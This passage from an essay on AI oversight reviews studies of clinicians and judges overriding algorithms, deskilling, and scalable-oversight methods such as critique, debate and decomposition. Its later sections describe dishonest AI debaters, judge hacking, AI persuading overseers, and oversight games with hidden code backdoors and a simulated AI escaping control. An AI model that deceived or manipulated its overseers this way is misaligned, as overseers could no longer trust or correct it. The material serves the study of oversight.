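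Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar argument by the philosopher Boisseau. They say that comparing AI with human experts was meant to prove only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI may be a new kind of case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

The reply seems right about accuracy. A thermometer understands nothing about fever, but a doctor should trust its reading over her hand on the patient's forehead. Understanding matters to accuracy if it helps someone recognise cases that the machine's training did not prepare it for. A radiologist who knows why blood looks bright on a CT scan may realise that an old surgical implant could produce a similar patch, even if the machine has never been tested on patients with implants. If her understanding helps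 in this way, her overrides will be right more often than wrong. A hybrid that is less accurate than its machine may still count as an expert on this theory of expertise, but its judgment gives a patient less reason to believe that she has a bleed than the machine's reading alone.

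## What experts do when they may overrule the machine

An expert who is less accurate than a machine improves its decisions only if her overrides are right more often than wrong. An override takes several steps. Suppose the head-scan tool reports no bleed. The radiologist has to *notice* something that doesn't fit, such as a thin bright line along the inside of the skull. She has to *doubt* the tool, not just her own eyes. She has to *investigate*, perhaps by looking at thinner slices or phoning the ward to ask whether the patient fell. Then she has to *decide* how much weight to give her evidence against the tool's. Finally, she has to *act* by signing a report that contradicts the tool, knowing colleagues may blame her if she is wrong.

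If she fails at any of the five steps, the machine's error gets through. She can also complete all five when the machine was right and introduce an error of her own. Premise 4, that an overseer who cannot verify the machine's conclusion adds nothing or does harm, could therefore be true both of experts who defer too much and of those who defer too little.

### Noticing that the machine has gone wrong

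Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that the same people can make both mistakes within an hour. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its recommendations so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

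The physicians classified 81% of the first ten sounds correctly and 58% of the last ten. Since the AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, they must have accepted 42% of its wrong recommendations. Accepting every recommendation in the first block would have given them a score of 90%, so they must have rejected roughly a tenth or more of the AI's correct recommendations there. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported this when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

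Making half of the participants give their own classification before they saw the AI's, a technique called *cognitive forcing*, did not help. In the last block this group scored 52%, about the same as guessing, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, the standard error of that gap is about seven points, so the gap could be due to chance. But the first group's unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the last recordings were not noticeably harder, and these physicians lost accuracy by abandoning correct answers.

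The physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question themselves instead of the machine. Given what they had been told, it was reasonable for physicians to doubt themselves whenever they disagreed with the AI. If a physician judges 80% of sounds correctly, the AI judges 96% correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 22% of sounds, and the AI will be right in about 86% of those disagreements.

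The physician should have noticed how often she and the AI disagreed. If the AI is always wrong, she will disagree with it on eight sounds in ten instead of about two. A run of disagreements is strong evidence of a malfunction, even though a single one is weak evidence, and someone who judges each case separately will miss it.

The experiment was small and artificial. The physicians had no patient to examine, and few real systems fail this quickly or completely. But subtler failures would presumably be even harder to notice, and working doctors are busier than volunteers in a quiet room.

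Specialists are also prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

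| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, and experience made a large difference only when it was wrong. A hospital that measures its radiologists' average accuracy with a good AI may therefore not discover which of them could catch the AI's mistakes. According to the review, the results don't transfer directly to practice because no real AI was involved.

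### Deciding how much the machine's answer should count

Radiologists who notice a disagreement still have to weigh the machine's evidence against their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

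Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average the estimates became no more accurate. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The average effect of the AI combines two opposite effects. Its predictions improved accuracy when they put the probability of disease near zero and reduced it when they were uncertain. For example, a radiologist who was rightly certain that a patient's lungs were clear might become less certain after seeing the AI's prediction of a 40% probability of disease.

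Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained the results. One was correlation neglect, or treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own although both came from the same X-ray. The other was *automation neglect*, or giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply those odds by nine. The new odds should be 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. If she gives the evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies by three, the square root of nine, and gets odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance.

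That is too low, but it's closer to the right answer than 20%. With automation neglect alone, the radiologists would still have done better with the AI than without it. Correlation neglect made the AI's predictions harmful in some cases. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, since they would give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. This counts against the usual form of in-the-loop review, in which the radiologist sees every case along with the AI's answer. Radiologists would still be useful, because the AI's own probability can show which cases they should read without it.

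### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail courts offer evidence about overrides with real consequences. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

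As in the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, and used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. The estimates involve some extrapolation, but several methods of extrapolating gave similar results.

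On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points among the people released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had similar experience, politics and demographics to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't consider. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone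 arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues also built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm had. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had in 1970, but the better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that their additional information helped them.

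Judges in this city usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so the better judges did not get that information from meeting the defendant. Much of it was already on paper, and a future algorithm could use some of it. Until then, premise 4 is true of most of these judges but not all. Seniority doesn't distinguish the two groups, so a court would have to measure each judge's overrides to know which group she is in.

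### Acting on a disagreement

An expert may conclude that the machine is wrong and follow it anyway because disagreeing is risky. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright thinks the recommendation may have reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can point to it, but one who overruled it has to defend the decision alone.

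Radiologists' willingness to disagree with a tool can also change as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some individuals rejected half of the flags, and others almost none.

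The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the tool was, or that they had stopped looking carefully. It is impossible to tell which from rejection rates without knowing how many flags were false. If 10% were false, rejecting 12% could be nearly perfect, but if 25% were false, the radiologists were accepting at least 13 false alarms in every 100 flags. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure because unnecessary blood thinners can harm patients without killing them.

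### Doctors with chatbots

Unlike these tools, chatbots can answer a doctor's questions, but early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now long out of date, did barely better than those without it, with a median score of 76% against 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

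A later trial had better results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases, which had no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a gap of several points in either direction.

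The two trials differed in so many ways that the contrast is hard to interpret. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that differences in the type of task, the available information, the scoring or how doctors used the chatbot could explain it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, allows a closer comparison because it reused the earlier diagnostic cases and scoring scheme. A version of GPT-4 with special instructions analysed the case, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Some of the seventy doctors saw the AI's analysis first, and others gave their own answers before seeing it.

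Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. Without AI, doctors scored 75%, close to the 74% in the earlier trial. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly more than either group. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the structured exchange, because the underlying model performed about as well in both. Doctors in the earlier trial may not have known how to question a chatbot, and the new version showed them its disagreements without being asked.

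That explanation is plausible but unproven. The doctors in the later trial may have had more practice with chatbots, since about two in three used generative AI at least monthly. The 75% was also the second group's score before they saw the AI's analysis, so part of their gain could have come from looking at the case twice.

The order made no clear difference to the overall score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. One reason may be that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is a poor check on them. Developers could prevent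 this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

Many doctors also skipped investigating. Of the 43 who answered first, 14 asked the AI nothing after reading its analysis, yet all 14 changed some of their answers. The changes usually helped, because the AI was usually right. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

None of these trials found that doctors improved on the chatbot. But the doctors and the chatbot read the same written cases, so the doctors had no evidence of their own to add. The trials are a fair test of whether doctors can use a chatbot's reasoning, but they are weak evidence about doctors who can examine the patient.

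### Skill after regular use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to step in when it fails, but takes away the practice they need to do so. *Deskilling* is when experts become less able to work unaided after regularly relying on a machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's point to current AI systems and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

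The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when they used the AI for only some patients, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 they examined without it. The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

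If the AI caused the drop, doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies became noticeably worse within months. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes could be responsible. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, nearly twice as many as before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Detection with the AI was only 25.3%, below the level the same doctors had reached without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain that too, but so could patients having fewer adenomas.

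A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 27.2% after it was taken away.

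Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked unaided, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any deskilling might therefore be temporary. For example, a doctor used to waiting for a green box on the screen may search less actively on a day without it, but search actively again once the box is permanently removed. Even temporary deskilling would matter for oversight, because overseers work while the machine is in use.

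The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss of skill. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors included a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors also gained experience throughout, which could have hidden some deskilling.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) suggests that some skills fade more than others when pilots rely on automation. In the study, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with the automation switched off. They could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those skills are closer to the ones an overseer needs, because noticing a problem requires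 knowing what should be happening.

### Experts who never had the skill

Trainees have more at stake, because they may never acquire the skills that their seniors could lose. The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they used AI and 39.5% while using it. Once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors' rate after the AI was removed was not detectably different from their original rate, so there was no measurable sign that they had learned from it.

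People learn to read scans by committing to an answer and finding out that it was wrong. A trainee gets fewer chances to do this if the AI's answer is already on the screen, and she never sees the cases the AI handles alone. Suppose a tool clears 70% of head scans without a radiologist. A trainee who would have read 10,000 scans now reads 3,000, most of them abnormal or unclear, and learns much less about how varied healthy brains can look. Years later, she may be responsible for noticing that the tool is clearing scans it shouldn't.

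In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and they had gained that experience by reading images themselves. Hospitals could rely for many years on overseers who trained before the AI arrived, so the loss of this skill might become visible only as they retire. This is a prediction, and the colonoscopy studies are far too short to test it.

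### Remedies and their evidence

Asking experts for their own judgment before they see the machine's is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing methods such as this one made people less likely than explanations did to accept an AI's wrong suggestions, but the participants were recruited online and were choosing ingredients for meals. Asking first did not help physicians assessing heart sounds, and doctors using chatbots made somewhat worse final decisions when they went first than when the AI did.

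There are still two reasons for experts to judge a case before seeing the machine's answer. It keeps them in practice. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, argue that doctors who compare what they hear with the AI's interpretation could keep their skill with a stethoscope, though this is an opinion rather than a finding. The stronger reason is that it leaves a record of the expert's own judgment. A hospital can use that record to count disagreements, which no physician did reliably in the heart-sounds experiment, and to check later whose answers were right.

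One way to test overseers directly is to plant known errors in the cases they review and measure how many they catch. Neely (2026) proposes this in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a consultant's commentary on the heart-sounds experiment. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the hospital can be fairly confident that their true catch rate for errors of that kind is between about 63% and 84%. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the machine really makes, and someone has to make sure that none of them reaches a patient.

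Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert, because people tend to miss what they rarely encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. This is a particular problem for people overseeing an accurate machine, because its errors become rarer as it improves. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. Airport security already works partly this way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. It is unknown whether this approach would work for doctors checking an AI.

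Regular practice without AI is a sensible response to deskilling, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations have some process for preserving skill. But there is little evidence that practice restores lost ability. The Norwegian trial cannot settle this, because Pedersen and colleagues did not measure the doctors' unaided performance during the period when they were using AI. Nobody knows how much practice would be needed. If the AI does improve detection, patients examined on practice days get worse care. Practising on recorded cases with known answers would avoid this, and the doctor would learn immediately when she was wrong, which she does not with real patients.

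The most direct evidence is for giving each reviewer fewer cases, although it comes from radiologists working without AI. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal pace and then about twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at the normal pace and in 16 of 60 at the faster one. The study is tiny, but the result is unsurprising, since a radiologist in a hurry has less time to notice and investigate anything odd.

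Hospitals have a strong incentive to do the opposite. In the study of lung clots, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled after the hospital system adopted the AI, while the system's total rose by only 16%. Much of the financial case for such a tool depends on radiologists reading faster, so a hospital that wants them to catch the tool's errors has to give up part of the saving.

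## Using AI systems to help people judge AI conclusions

Even with more time and practice, radiologists would still have to find the machine's errors alone. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed giving overseers help from AI. If an AI helper can point an overseer to a fact that shows a conclusion is wrong, she doesn't have to re-derive the conclusion or master the data behind it. Premises 3 and 4 would then be true, at most, of overseers who work without such help.

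*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are, usually with help from other AI systems. Most of the research is about training. Developers train models partly on people's verdicts, so a person who approves convincing mistakes teaches the model to make more of them. The same methods could also help a doctor decide whether to accept an AI system's diagnosis. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares someone in this position to the judge in *consultancy*, an experimental set-up in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually use consultancy as the baseline for testing other methods.

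The evidence for these methods comes from experiments. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI developer has been documented using them in production.

### Testing help on questions with known answers

Nobody can score an overseer on questions that only the machine can answer. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and recruit judges who know less than the system they are judging. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, proposed this design in 2021. It is known as *sandwiching*, because the system's ability lies between that of the judges and that of experts. The experimenters measure how accurate the judges are alone and with help, and calculate how much of the gap to the experts the help closes:

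$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy with help} - \text{accuracy alone}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{accuracy alone}}$$

Suppose medical students correctly judge whether a chatbot's diagnosis is right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system's help, while specialists do so 90% of the time. The help closes half of the gap. This is the closest test available before a system outperforms specialists, though it doesn't prove that the help would also work for specialists judging such a system.

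### Critique

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a severe headache. A chatbot reads her record and concludes that she has a migraine and can go home, because her CT scan showed no bleeding. In fact, she has a small bleed around the brain.

In *critique*, another model looks for flaws in the conclusion. Here, the critic might write that the patient's headache began at 6 a.m., that the hospital scanned her at 8 p.m., and that CT misses more of these bleeds after six hours. The doctor might never have noticed the delay herself, but she can easily confirm the two times in the record. She then looks up the claim about CT and orders a lumbar puncture.

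In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people given a model's critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in written summaries. Critics also report flaws that don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many programming errors as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person was still useful, mainly for filtering out the critic's false reports.

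### Decomposition

In *decomposition*, a model splits a question into parts that a person can check. "Can this patient go home?" might become four questions: when the headache began, how quickly it reached its worst, when the hospital scanned her, and how often a scan taken that late misses a bleed. The doctor can ask the patient the first two, find the third in her record, and look up the fourth. If a part is still too hard to check, the model splits it again.

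Some parts will still require judgment, such as how strongly twenty years of migraines count against a bleed today. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for AI safety research, where experts may disagree about how much one experiment proves. It concludes that breaking a question into parts still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

Splitting a judgment into smaller questions can also leave out the one that matters. If none of the questions covers when the scan took place, the doctor can answer them all correctly and still wrongly send the patient home. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini made a similar omission when it broke down a possibly deceptive conversation into questions about gardening.

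### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In the headache case, one model argues for migraine and cites the woman's long history of migraines. The other argues for a bleed and replies that this headache reached its worst within seconds, which her migraines never did. The first model says that they sometimes did, and quotes a clinic letter that mentions "sudden" attacks. The second quotes the letter's next sentence, which says that the pain builds over an hour. The doctor can see which model is misleading her by reading two sentences, although she could not have known in advance that this letter would matter.

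The hope behind AI debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. An argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false claim or bad inference. The honest debater needs to find only one such flaw, which the dishonest debater then has to defend. If the dishonest debater supports a false claim with further claims, either one of those claims or the inference from them must also be wrong, and the honest debater can attack that next. If each claim depends on ten others, the case depends on 10,000 basic claims after four rounds, but the judge has to check only the one that the debaters have reached.

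This argument has a mathematical version. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Irving and his co-authors proved that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can get correct answers to any problem in a class called PSPACE. Mathematicians widely believe that many of these problems are far too hard for such a judge to solve alone.

Real debaters do not play perfectly, and the honest one may be unable to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Beth Barnes described this as the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 steps, each of which looks 99% certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument probably fails somewhere. But the honest debater cannot say where, and a judge who examines any single step will probably find nothing wrong. *Calibrating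 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later theoretical work on conditions under which debate works despite such arguments.

Debate can also fail because of the judge. If she tends to believe whichever side sounds more technical, a model trained to win debates can learn to sound technical, a problem known as *judge hacking*.

### Experiments with debate

The best result for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered two-option questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the stories, either argued both sides in a debate or acted as a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

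| Judges | Alone | Single adviser | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Probably at least 89% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

For human judges, debate closed between 70% and 97% of the gap, depending on whether people who read the story would score 100% or 89%. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. This supports the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, at least when someone argues against them.

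The experiment suited debate well, though. Debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Without that check, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story. The judges could also have understood the text if they had been given it, whereas a radiologist usually has the scan but may be unable to see what the machine has found in it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested gaps in both information and ability, using AI models as judges on nine tasks that included mathematics and science questions. Judges answered more accurately with debate than with a single adviser on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judges could not see, debate also made the judges more accurate than they were unaided. When the judges had the same information but were weaker models, debate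 helped little or not at all.

They also let the single adviser choose which answer to argue for, as a real chatbot does. Judges believed it just as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though they also rejected slightly more right ones.

More recent evidence about human judges is weaker. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of at most 100 words. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference. The starting figure is below 50% because the researchers had about half of the judges start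 with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of those beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above what people would score by guessing.

The accuracy of several people's combined verdicts, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been due to chance.

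An experiment by Carro and colleagues raises doubts about whether truth has an advantage. Panels of three AI judges discussed their verdicts after a debate. When all three were copies of the same model, a judge outnumbered by the other two gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. When the judges were different models, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. These results come from discussions among judges, so they are only indirect evidence about debaters.

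Even with the 88% accuracy from the science-fiction experiment, a debate would be better used to decide which of an accurate machine's conclusions to check than to overrule them. Suppose the machine reads 950 of 1,000 head scans correctly, and a debate leads the radiologist to the right answer 88% of the time, whether the machine is right or wrong. If she always followed the debate, she would get 880 right, 70 fewer than the machine. The debate would go against the machine in 44 of its 50 errors, but also in 114 of its 950 correct readings, so the machine would be wrong in only 28% of those 158 cases. Sending those 158 patients for another test instead would give the hospital a chance to catch the 44 errors.

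### Larger gaps between judge and system

Oversight may work for a small gap in ability and fail for a large one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for every one lost. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points weaker in general ability:

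| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. The other games have far lower success rates, but random players almost never win them. The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Success rates fall further as the capability gap between the overseer and the system being overseen grows.

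More hopefully, stronger judges were more accurate in the main debate test, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. Improving the judge may therefore help even if the debaters also improve. But every player was an AI model told to deceive or detect deception in a simplified game, so the percentages are not forecasts for doctors.

### Whether help preserves people's corrections

Like explanations, help from an AI system can raise people's average accuracy while they catch fewer of the AI's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how often people are right when the AI is wrong. It defines the *opportunity* as the share of all questions on which this happens, and the *risk* as the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right. In the earlier head-scan example, the radiologist correctly reads 30 of the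 scans the machine gets wrong and misreads 80 of those it gets right, so the opportunity is 3% and the risk is 8%.

One study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people recruited online, on 3,957 questions, including some about spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

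The study adapted the two kinds of help that Xu and colleagues had tried. Sonnet suggested three possible answers, and Google's Gemini broke questions into parts so that people could answer the ones it was unsure about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But people became less accurate on the questions that the AI system helping them got wrong. Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong, and people's accuracy on those fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

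Decomposition often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not prove the help caused the losses, and the participants were not experts. Still, the help an overseer receives could itself make premise 4 true of her. The researchers suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in an earlier fact-checking experiment.

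### Helpers that make the same mistakes

A critic trained on similar data may miss the same bleed as the system it is checking. The same study measured error correlation on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, although different companies developed them, and 0.41 between people and a model.

Suppose two readers each get 50 of 1,000 head scans wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only two or three scans. With a correlation of 0.60, they would both be wrong on about 31, so the second reader could catch only 19 of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.41, they would both be wrong on about 22, so the second could catch 28. (The correlations for head scans could be quite different.) This is a reason to keep a human reader even if another AI model is more accurate than she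 is.

Buying the helper from another company is therefore not enough to make it independent. Giving it different evidence is more promising. If the first system reads only the scan, the helper could read the doctor's notes and the patient's earlier results. Even a helper that misreads the same scans as the first system can still be useful for finding contradictions in the record, since it can check a scan's date without interpreting the image correctly.

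### Moving trust to the helper

The doctor needs to trust the helper less if it directs her to something she can check, such as a time in the record. If she accepts its verdict because it is usually right, opponents of these methods can object that she has only replaced trust in one opaque system with trust in another. An AI critic that finds no flaw gives her nothing to check, so she has to rely on its track record. The hospital can establish one by testing the critic on planted errors, as it would test a human reviewer.

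People are poor at working out how accurate a helper is unless they find out when it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People in that condition clearly had not learned which adviser to trust, though the reversal is not good evidence that wrong advice is more persuasive, since Jones and colleagues treat the two advisers as equally persuasive there. Each person had only five conversations, and a doctor who works with a helper for years could learn more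 if she finds out which patients it was wrong about.

### Persuasive helpers

An AI helper could also talk the overseer out of a correct judgment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

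AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that they had been lied to was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a doctor who has to decide within the hour.

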